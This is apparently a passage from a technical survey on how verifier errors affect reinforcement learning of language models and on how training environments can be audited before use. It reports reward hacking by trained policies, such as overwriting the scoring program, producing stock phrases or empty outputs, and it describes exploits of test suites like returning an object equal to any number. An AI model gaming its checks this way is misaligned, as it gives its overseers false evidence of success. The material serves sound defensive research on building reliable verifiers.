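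Calculating Youden's index (J) separately for each task shows the difference. A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate is 1. If a fraction s of the wrong attempts match the key, the false-positive rate is s, and J = 1 − s − 1 = −s. J is therefore negative when the key matches a common mistake, and zero when no attempt matches the key, in which case the rollouts are merely wasted.

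For example, suppose a task has a wrong answer key, the policy solves the task 30% of the time, and 40% of its wrong attempts match the key. The observed pass rate is then 0.28, and 93% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. But J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is −0.4, so training lowers the probability of the correct answer. If 30% of the tasks in a data set are like this and the others have perfect keys, the average J is still 0.58, so the average would not reveal the problem.

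Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. When every key was wrong, accuracy was 8.6 points lower on MATH-500 and 11.4 points lower on AIME than with clean data. The model's reasoning on AIME problems also shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. Gupta and Joshi report an average drop of 1.5 points across five benchmarks when 10% of keys were wrong. They also found that the forward correction failed on this data even with the true error rates, which is expected if the correction requires a positive J on each task.

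The kind of error doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also describes experiments that replace correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings test performance stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% of keys wrong. Zhu and Kang report measurable losses at 20–30%. A loss of one or two points could fit both descriptions. In Zhu and Kang's work, as mentioned in the previous section, 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct, so a data set with "30% wrong keys" may contain fewer unless someone rechecks them.

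Training reward is not a reliable way to detect wrong answer keys. In most settings of the weak-supervision experiments, it fell as the share of wrong keys rose. But when Llama trained on MATH problems, the reward curves were nearly identical at every error rate, because the model learned the wrong answers about as fast as the right ones.

### What happens when a trainer keeps only mixed groups

Many training programs drop groups whose rewards are all the same. If the verifier accepts even a few wrong answers, tasks that the policy can't solve make up a surprisingly large share of the groups that remain.

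In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, the policy can't solve 600 prompts and solves the other 400 with a pass rate of 0.3. With a perfect verifier, all 600 unsolvable prompts give uniform groups, and dropping them is harmless. If the verifier instead accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, an unsolvable prompt gives a mixed group with probability 1 − 0.98⁸ = 14.9%, which makes about 90 mixed groups. The solvable prompts have an observed pass rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314, and 95% of them, about 380, give mixed groups. Of the 470 groups that remain after the uniform ones are dropped, 90 (19%) come from unsolvable prompts, and every positive reward in those 90 is an error.

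The share depends strongly on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Mixed groups from unsolvable prompts | Mixed groups from solvable prompts | Share from unsolvable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 377 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 24 | 378 | 6% |
| 2% | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| 5% | 202 | 385 | 34% |
| 10% | 342 | 390 | 47% |

The same 90 false groups would affect the update even without filtering. But if a trainer refills the batch to 1,000 groups that pass the filter, about 190 of them will be false. The filter checks only whether a group's rewards differ, so it can't distinguish a task the policy has begun to solve from one on which the verifier made an error.

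GRPO also gives these errors extra weight, because when only one rollout in a group of eight is rewarded, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. In the example, 93% of the mixed groups from unsolvable prompts contain just one reward. On the solvable prompts, a rewarded rollout gets an average advantage of 1.34. The unsolvable prompts therefore account for 9% of all rewards but 15% of the total positive advantage. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would lower that share of the advantage to 12%.

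Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, make a similar point about lucky guesses. A policy that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and if only one rollout in a group is correct, it gets the same large weight whether it was a lucky guess or a sound solution. They class 56% of a standard set of 7,500 mathematics problems as guessable to some degree, because the answers are small whole numbers, simple fractions or similar. However, the chance of guessing correctly is under 5% for nearly all of these. Their alternative gives every rewarded rollout the same weight and scales the negative weights to balance the positive ones. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

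Random false positives reward rollouts that have little in common, so their effects tend to cancel over many groups. If the rewarded rollouts share a feature, the effects add up instead.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, for example with a particular word, a stock opening or an empty answer.

Take a set of tasks that the policy can't solve, and a trigger that always earns full reward and appears in 1% of rollouts. At first, the verifier's false-positive rate is only 1%. About 8% of groups of eight contain the trigger, usually in a single rollout, which then gets the largest possible advantage. The verifier treats the trigger exactly as it would a correct solution, so the policy learns it in the same way, and the equation for a perfect verifier applies with the frequency of the trigger in place of p. The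 makeup of the groups changes as the trigger spreads:

| Rollouts with the trigger (also the false-positive rate) | All rewards 0 | Mixed | All rewards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

The verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 99% because the policy's rollouts have changed, although the verifier is the same. The reward and the share of mixed groups change just as they would if the policy were mastering the tasks. By the end, wrong rollouts earn full reward and the groups are uniform again.

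Repairing the verifier is unlikely to reverse this easily. A policy that produces the trigger in 99% of its rollouts would then get a reward of 0 almost every time, so its groups would still be uniform and it would have almost nothing to learn from. The trainer would probably have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

#### Competition with correct answers

On tasks that the policy can solve, the trigger competes with correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived when it gains ground, for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let h be the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. Let d_C, d_W and d_R be the average directions ∇ log π(y) over correct rollouts, wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, and rejected rollouts. The share h grows if and only if

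(d_W − d_C) · (d_C − d_R) + h‖d_W − d_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if a step that favours correct rollouts over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct rollouts. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so accepted errors can spread faster as they become more common.

In the simplest case, the policy has one task and a separate logit for each of the three kinds of response. The left side then equals 2h − 1, so accepted errors gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted rollouts. A rare trigger would therefore become less likely relative to a common correct answer. But a language model uses the same weights for every task. On tasks it can't solve, no correct answers offset the trigger, and a habit learned there can carry over to other tasks. This fits a finding that Gupta and Joshi report from Wu and colleagues. Policies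 that could overwrite the program that scored them exploited this most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

Moya and colleagues also proved that a training log containing only the verifier's verdicts can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers, because the log would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting these errors requires outside information, such as a person checking some of the accepted rollouts. In the paper's language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, until a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

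#### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) deliberately added different errors to a verifier for simple reasoning tasks to separate their effects. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with an accurate verifier gave a pass rate of 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the pass rate ended at 0.6%. When it instead accepted any answer that began with a stock phrase, the pass rate levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors mostly delayed learning.

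The loss grew with how often the policy produced the trigger before training, multiplied by how much more reward the trigger earned than other responses. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because that trigger earned too little. This suggests that the danger depends on how difficult the task is. A response that earns 0.5 on average is worse than usual for a policy that averages 0.8, but better than usual for one that averages 0.3.

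Xin points out that corrections take only an error rate as input, whereas the outcome here depends on the pattern of the errors. Occasional accurate rewards helped only partly. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a trusted verifier every ten steps, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required a trusted verifier every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

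Policies have also found errors that nobody planted. These are some of the cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey:

| Verifier | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Judge that accepts some stock phrases | 94.3% of outputs became one such phrase |
| Judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on mathematics | Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs |
| Checker for logic puzzles that tests only the given cases | True performance stalled from about step 250 while the reward rose |
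| Scoring program that the policy can overwrite | The policy exploited it in 99.9% of attempts and truly solved 1.2% of problems |

If the judge in the first row accepts the phrase every time, 62% of groups of eight have uniform rewards because all eight responses use the phrase. For the overwritten scoring program, the figure is 99%.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they used language models to predict the results of unit tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score ended at 0.869, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The researchers trained with each judge only once and didn't identify a specific exploit.

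A policy can't exploit a trigger that it never produces, and its earlier training also affects whether it finds an available exploit. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began to exploit the scoring program within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to exploit the program, and their true reward only levelled off.

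#### Errors that do not spread

False positives can stay harmless through a long run. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the original, incomplete tests for MBPP, and Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, probably because each gap was specific to one problem. For example, a program that passes because one problem's tests omit negative numbers teaches the policy nothing it can use on the next problem.

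Systematic false negatives tend to do less damage, because the policy gets more reward by learning to avoid them. Policies have learned to put their answers in the box that a checker required, and to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected English. The policy may pick up an odd habit, but it still has to solve the task. If the checker rejects every correct answer in a subject, however, the policy can't avoid the false negatives, and it reaches a plateau.

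Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that the rate mainly determines how much harm a given kind of error does. The extreme cases support this well, since a trigger that was rare before training can cause a collapse, while random errors in 40% of rewards may lower scores by a few points. There is much less evidence for agents that use tools, for which Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers but no training studies.

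### Why random rewards sometimes seem to help

If rewards are random, J is zero and accuracy should not improve. But Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

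Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they think strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Random advantages cancel on average, but clipping can treat common and rare tokens differently. If the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. If that habit suits the benchmark, accuracy rises without any information from the reward.

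Other researchers attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model, and contamination would explain why the gains faded on the newer AIME problems. But it doesn't explain how random rewards would bring out memorized answers, so an effect like clipping may still contribute.

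A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a training signal and that the strength of the model matters more. In their experiments, random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family, which is hard to explain by contamination of Qwen alone. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Random rewards don't reliably help Qwen models either. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems when J was zero, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing in mathematics when Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards. The large gains seem to require a particular combination of model and benchmark. That combination is common, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Before crediting an improvement to a verifier, a researcher can repeat the training with random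 rewards and test both policies on problems published after the model was built.

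## How can an environment be tested before training?

Because a verifier's verdicts can't reveal its own errors, a test needs attempts whose correctness someone has established independently. A designer can prepare such attempts before training starts, while a fault costs only a repair and not a spoiled run. These are the main checks, in the order in which one would run them:

| What the tester runs | Expected result | Faults that a different result reveals |
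|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Zero | The starting state already satisfies the verifier, or missing results count as passes |
| The reference solution | Full marks | Broken setup, wrong answer key, crashing verifier |
| Valid alternative solutions | Full marks | Requirements that the task never stated |
| Near-misses and damaged solutions | Less than full marks | Requirements that the verifier never checks |
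| The same attempt, graded again | The same verdict | Chance, timing, leftover files |
| An adversarial agent | No undeserved reward | Exploitable errors |

The do-nothing and reference checks need no new solutions, so they come first. The adversarial agent comes last because it needs a capable model and many attempts, which would be wasted on faults that a simpler check could have found.

The leap-year bug can serve as an example. Suppose the faulty function always gives February 28 days, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it passes all four tests in the designer's first draft:

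- 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2023 is 365 days.
- 1 January to 1 February 2024 is 31 days.
- If the end date comes before the start date, the function raises an error with a particular message.
- A thousand calls finish within 50 milliseconds.

The draft looks reasonable, but each of the six checks finds a fault in it or in its repairs.

### Doing nothing

The tester starts the environment, ends the attempt at once and runs the verifier. The reward should be 0, but in the example it is 1. The second test uses a leap year, but its dates don't span 29 February, so the faulty function still passes. The designer changes the dates to 1 February and 1 March 2024 so that they include the leap day.

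Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, tested a do-nothing agent on 300 tasks in business software, such as ordering parts and scheduling production, and it scored zero on all of them. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, did worse in an earlier audit they cite, where a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

Its successor, τ²-bench, has a similar fault. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 146 τ²-bench tasks and found 24 in which the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also ends with the right database. On 23 of these, the verifier checks only the database and gives that agent full marks. To fix such a task, the designer would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

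A starting state can also contain something that looks like a solution. In one scientific task, the agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the environment includes a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. The official tests reject the placeholder. But when Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write their own verifiers for the task, several of these verifiers accepted it, including one that checked only that the program returned a point on the plate.

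Passing this check is weak evidence, because a verifier that rejects everything also passes it.

### The reference solution

Next, the tester carries out the reference solution with the same tools that the policy will have. In the example, the reference solution correctly returns 29 days but fails the new test, which expects 30 because the designer counted both end dates.

When a reference solution fails its tests, the fault may lie in the solution, the starting state, the installed software or the verifier. In the Veritas study, reference solutions failed the tests for 22 of the 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Another ten tasks produced no verdict, and one environment didn't build. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to their own setup and don't count them as defects in the benchmark. The distinction matters little for training, because a policy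 in the same setup would also get no reward for a correct solution.

Anchor is designed to prevent such disagreements by generating every part of a task from one specification. A domain expert and an engineer write the rules of a workflow as a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the limits on them and the quantity to minimize, usually cost. A solver then finds an optimal solution, and the program generates the instructions, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier. The verifier accepts any final state that meets the constraints at the optimal cost, so the agent doesn't have to copy the solver's plan. The reference solutions received full marks on all 300 tasks.

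Since the reference and the verifier come from the same program, their agreement is weaker evidence than if two people had written them separately. If the specification leaves out a rule about delivery dates, for example, both will omit it. Rana and Ivanov therefore have a language model compare the parts, and they flag any attempt that meets every constraint at a lower cost than the supposed optimum, since this can happen only if the specification or the verifier is wrong.

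A task that passes both checks can still give uniform rewards. Rana and Ivanov stopped some runs early because open-weight models working from screenshots had earned no points in more than 500 trials.

### Valid alternatives

A policy's correct solutions rarely match the reference exactly, so a verifier that accepts only the reference would give the policy zero reward on almost every attempt. The tester therefore needs correct solutions that differ from the reference. One such solution to the leap-year bug replaces the faulty arithmetic with Python's date library. It fails the draft test suite because its error message is worded differently, so the designer relaxes the test to check only the type of error.

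Simple alternative correct solutions are easy to generate for testing a verifier. Zhang and colleagues took the reference solutions for τ²-bench and added harmless steps, such as looking up a record without changing it. None of the 146 verifiers rejected these versions. The same team also audited MCP-Atlas, where one model judges answers to all 500 tasks by comparing them with a list of factual claims. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were only 4% off.

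Over-strictness is a much bigger problem when language models write the verifiers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 agent tasks, given the task's instructions and environment. They then ran the verifiers on hidden test cases containing 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

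The benchmark's main score is the sum of these two rates minus 100, which is Youden's index (J) as a percentage. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the main comparison, 62.1 (J = 0.62).

This average comes from an uneven distribution. In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every test case for their task caused 88–96% of the wrong rejections. In a separate set of verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote under four conditions, between 68 and 75 of the 222 rejected every test case. Training with these verifiers would give every rollout a reward of 0 on about a third of the tasks.

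One model-written verifier graded a banking task in which the agent had to submit a credit-card application. It rejected all nine valid solutions because the model's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes.

The models tested their verifiers, but often with solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers from 12 tasks. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that the verifier's unjustified rule allowed. For the other eight, no complete solution had passed the verifier in the model's tests. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is.

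A second person or model that solves the task without seeing the reference solution may find a valid approach that is missing from the designer's list of alternatives.

### Near-misses and damaged solutions

The opposite test uses solutions that are almost right. For the leap-year bug, the designer can try three wrong patches. One handles only 2024, another treats every fourth year as a leap year, and a third treats no century year as a leap year, even those divisible by 400. All three pass the draft suite because the only leap-year February it tests is in 2024. The designer adds tests for the number of days from 1 February to 1 March, which is 28 in 1900 and 29 in 2000. The 1900 test catches the second patch, and the 2000 test catches the other two.

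A program can produce near-misses by removing one step from a reference solution or changing one value to a neighbouring one. On τ²-bench, 89 of the 146 verifiers rejected every near-miss. Another 33 rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average they rejected 53% of the near-misses for their task. The remaining 24 verifiers belonged to the tasks with an unchanged database.

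Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with handwritten tests, by removing one block of changed lines at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. When they removed a single line instead, the patch still received full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the line was only a comment or documentation.

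A damaged solution can still be correct, so someone has to inspect the ones that pass. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the researchers cut the reference scripts short or corrupted their output files. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results, but 34 of these met every requirement. The other ten were verifier errors and came from six tasks.

#### Near-misses from the verifier's code

Generic damage can miss a verifier's particular weaknesses. For Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the scoring programs for 82 tasks. It reported 723 faults, and a second model tried to refute them but could not refute 158. The researchers then tested 70 of the reported faults by running a solution. They confirmed 36 and refuted two, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't score full marks in their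 setup.

The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Including the untested faults would raise this to 62, but those rest only on the judgment of two models. Most of the 158 surviving reports were about scoring that was too lenient. One scoring program compared five totals and gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searched an analysis script for certain text patterns and passed a solution that had replaced patients' survival times with random numbers.

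#### Changes that nobody requested

A solution can also complete the task but make changes the task didn't ask for. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests for this by editing correct runs on two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the business software ServiceNow. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, and others added an unrequested change. Abrich confirmed each error by examining the resulting database separately from the verifier.

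| Edit to a correct run | AppWorld: confirmed wrong passes | WorkArena: confirmed wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

In AppWorld, the unrequested change was a repeat of the last action. In one task, the agent asks colleagues to pay their share of a dinner. The verifier accepted a run that sent one person the same request twice, because it matched requests to people without counting the requests. Another 33 repeated actions passed, but they added nothing to the database, so Abrich doesn't count them as errors. The six confirmed errors came from only two task templates, with three variants each.

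In WorkArena, the agent filled in an extra field on a form. The verifier detects this using a marker in the web page, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the marker. When the verifier ran after every field instead of only at the end, it caught many more cases, but still missed all eight in which the agent filled a text or reference field last. The 36 runs exclude 48 that Abrich couldn't evaluate, for example because the field was read-only.

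Abrich chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these numbers don't measure how common such gaps are. But the gaps can make rewards match when they should differ. If four rollouts send the correct payment requests and four send a duplicate, all eight get full marks, so training doesn't favor the correct ones. The repairs were small. With a count added, the two AppWorld templates rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run.

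### Grading the same attempt twice

The tester saves a finished attempt, restores the starting conditions and grades the attempt again. In the example, the speed test passes when the machine is idle but sometimes fails when many rollouts run at once. The prompt doesn't mention speed, so the designer removes the test.

When the judging model for MCP-Atlas graded identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. This happened even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Ordinary tests can also give different verdicts between runs, and Zhang and colleagues excluded two of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason.

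Grading a solution two or three times catches only severe instability. If a verifier accepts a certain solution 90% of the time, three gradings will agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. In training, eight identical copies of that solution would receive mixed rewards 57% of the time, and the policy would be updated as if some copies were better than others. Solutions near the boundary between right and wrong are therefore worth grading more times, because a judge is most likely to be inconsistent on them.

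Stable verdicts can still be wrong, for example when the answer key is faulty.

### An adversarial agent

For the last check, the tester asks a capable agent to earn the reward without doing the task. In the leap-year example, the agent might make the function return an object that Python treats as equal to any number, so it passes every date test. The designer can block this by requiring the function to return an ordinary integer.

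The designer might also run the tests in a clean container and copy in only the file that contains the function, so that the agent can't tamper with anything else. But then a valid fix that puts the leap-year rule in a new file would fail. So the tester has to rerun the earlier checks after each repair to the environment.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how many environments an agent could exploit. Across 1,860 command-line tasks, three models found at least one exploit in 409, or 22%, without seeing the verifier's code. A language model judged which successes were exploits, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 49 environments they checked by hand.

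They then automated the repairs. Their method moves the verifier into a separate container and copies in only the files it needs. One agent, which can see the verifier's code, then looks for exploits, and another repairs whatever the first one finds. The program keeps a repair only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can solve the task from the original instructions. The search then repeats on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds on Terminal-Bench.

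The agents that made the repairs were weaker than the models that later tested the result. These are the success rates per attempt for one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5, before and after the whole procedure:

| Benchmark | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
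| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

KernelBench contains tasks that require writing fast programs for graphics processors, and SETA contains automatically generated command-line tasks. On all three benchmarks, most attacks still succeeded when the attacker could read the verifier's code.

Honest attempts matter as much as attacks, because a verifier can stop every exploit by rejecting everything. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three tests for repairs, the success rate of attacks with the code fell further on Terminal-Bench, from 63.1% to 57.5%, but honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. In one task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but no longer copied a file that a fresh agent's valid solution needed, and that agent's failure revealed the mistake.

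A few failed attacks don't prove that a verifier is safe. After the repairs, three attempts produced no successful attack on 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without the code. But an exploit that works on 20% of attempts has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. A policy in training may make thousands of attempts, and it learns from each success.

### Which checks catch a useless verifier

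Three obviously bad verifiers show why a tester can't rely on one or two of the checks:

| Check | Always accepts | Always rejects | Accepts only the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Reference solution | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| Valid alternatives | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Near-misses | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Same attempt again | Passes | Passes | Passes |
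| Adversarial agent | Caught | Passes | Passes, unless the agent finds the reference |

Running a do-nothing agent detects a verifier that always accepts, running the reference solution detects one that always rejects, and running a valid alternative detects one that accepts only the reference. Anchor's two basic checks would not catch a verifier that accepts only the reference, although it would leave most policies without any reward.

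The prepared solutions can have faults of their own. Yin and colleagues therefore put the verifiers and test cases for their benchmark through a screening procedure, Verifier4Verifier, which has six steps:

- Compare the verifier's verdict on every test case with the intended one.
- Grade each case again from the same starting state.
- Record which versions of the case and the verifier produced each verdict.
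- Look for cases that give the verifier identical information but should receive opposite verdicts.
- Confirm that the cases would expose each of the three bad verifiers in the table.
- Weaken one of the verifier's checks at a time and see whether any verdict changes.

The last step is called mutation testing. If deleting the leap-year test for 1900 doesn't change the verdict on any prepared solution, the tester needs another near-miss whose verdict depends on that test. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes, and the test cases for the tasks they kept detected all of them.

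The screening removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of these, a shared program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Because a single fault affected all 35, their number is a poor measure of how carefully the tasks were written. Another Terminal-Bench task counted a check as successful when the browser had failed to start, and the last gave opposite verdicts on the same solution. The other eight removed tasks included five whose answer keys conflicted with their instructions and three from SWE-bench Verified that gave full marks for an empty test report.

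### Do repaired environments train better models?

Most of these studies measure verdicts on fixed solutions, and the number of faulty tasks isn't enough to predict how much the faults would harm a policy. In the MBPP experiment described earlier, for example, the gaps in the tests did little harm. Training the same policy on the original and repaired versions of an environment would measure the harm directly, but the studies of Anchor, VerifierBench, Veritas, AppWorld and WorkArena, and verifier hardening didn't do this.

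The TinyV experiments made the comparison for answer checkers in mathematics and found a small gain. For agents, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous 2026 study cited by Abrich, found that making half of the training verifiers too lenient lowered true performance by 7 points.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, compared whole environments before and after repair. They had a language model generate 500 small websites, such as shops and banks, with tasks to complete on them. Before repair, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Every attempt at the others would fail because of broken links, missing buttons or contradictory data. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of completable tasks to 94.8%.

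Repairs had to make whole tasks possible as well as remove individual faults. Simple checks of links and data formats reduced the average number of defects per website from 12.4 to 9.8, but the share of tasks with a working route rose only to 53.2%, and people who tried the tasks succeeded less often than before.

The researchers then used PPO to train a small policy with fewer than 10 million parameters. It learned poorly on the raw websites and better on the repaired ones. With the full method, it completed 58.7% of tasks on websites it hadn't seen in training. When they left out the check that each task was possible, the share of tasks that could be completed fell to 75.6%, and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5%.

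Besides repairs, the full method gave partial credit for progress, such as reaching the right page or creating the right record. This lets failed attempts at a long task earn different rewards. Without partial credit, the success rate fell to 42.6%, although the websites were just as sound.

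## When no attempt succeeds, is the task too hard or broken?

A group of eight zeros has the same effect on training whatever caused it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model couldn't do the task at all. A wrong answer key could have produced the same log. A sound task may become useful as the policy improves, but a broken one wastes rollouts until someone repairs or removes it.

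### What a run of failures can establish

If each attempt has probability q of being recorded as a pass, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After four failures the bound is 53%, because at any higher pass rate four failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

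The bound limits how often the verifier gives a reward, which isn't the same as how often the model solves the task. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share FNR of correct rollouts, q is at least p(1 − FNR), so the true pass rate p can be as high as the bound divided by 1 − FNR:

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on q | Bound on p if the verifier rejects half of correct rollouts | Bound on p if it rejects all of them |
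|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 62% | 100% |
| 16 | 17% | 34% | 100% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 9.1% | 100% |

The last column shows why a zero pass rate is ambiguous. However many attempts fail, we can't tell whether the model never solves the task or the verifier never accepts a solution.

A task may still be useful for training after 64 failed attempts. If the verifier is perfect, the pass rate could be as high as 4.6%, and at that rate 31% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

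The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if the same fault stops all of them. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks that no agent solved. On one, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work, so they provide no information about difficulty. The other looks hard, because 33 attempts failed although the reference solution passed, and the median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens.

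### Mistakes shared by the reference and the verifier

A passing reference solution shows that the verifier accepts at least one answer, but that answer may be wrong. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence found this problem in tasks it built for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. A coding agent turned science problems from Stack Exchange and research papers into 9,220 tasks, and an open model attempted each task four times to measure its difficulty. The leading cause of false scores of zero out of four was what the team calls a concordant bug. The reference solution and the verifier derive the answer in the same way and make the same mistake, so the verifier accepts the wrong reference answer and rejects every correct one.

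For example, suppose a task asks for the width of a rectangle that has an area of 40 and is 3 longer than it is wide. The correct equation is x² + 3x − 40 = 0, so the width is 5. If the designer writes −3x by mistake, the positive solution is 8. A reference solution and a verifier that both use this equation will agree on 8, and a model that answers 5 will get no reward.

The K2 Team therefore doesn't let the two share any derivation code, and it trusts a hard score only after a third, independent check has substituted the expected answer back into the original problem. In the example, a width of 8 gives a length of 11 and an area of 88, which exposes the error. Substitution works when the problem states conditions the answer must meet. Other answers must be derived again. In the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, several independent solvers rederived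 the answer to a mathematics question, and the question counted as sound only if they agreed.

#### Patterns in the failed attempts

The failed attempts can also help identify the fault. The K2 Team's agent sorts them into classes such as a rejected correct answer, an ambiguous instruction, a timeout or a tool error. It treats an instruction as ambiguous if every attempt misreads the same clause, and it suspects the verifier if every attempt gives the same "wrong" answer. The agent repairs these faults and measures the task again. It keeps genuinely difficult tasks and never counts infrastructure failures as difficulty.

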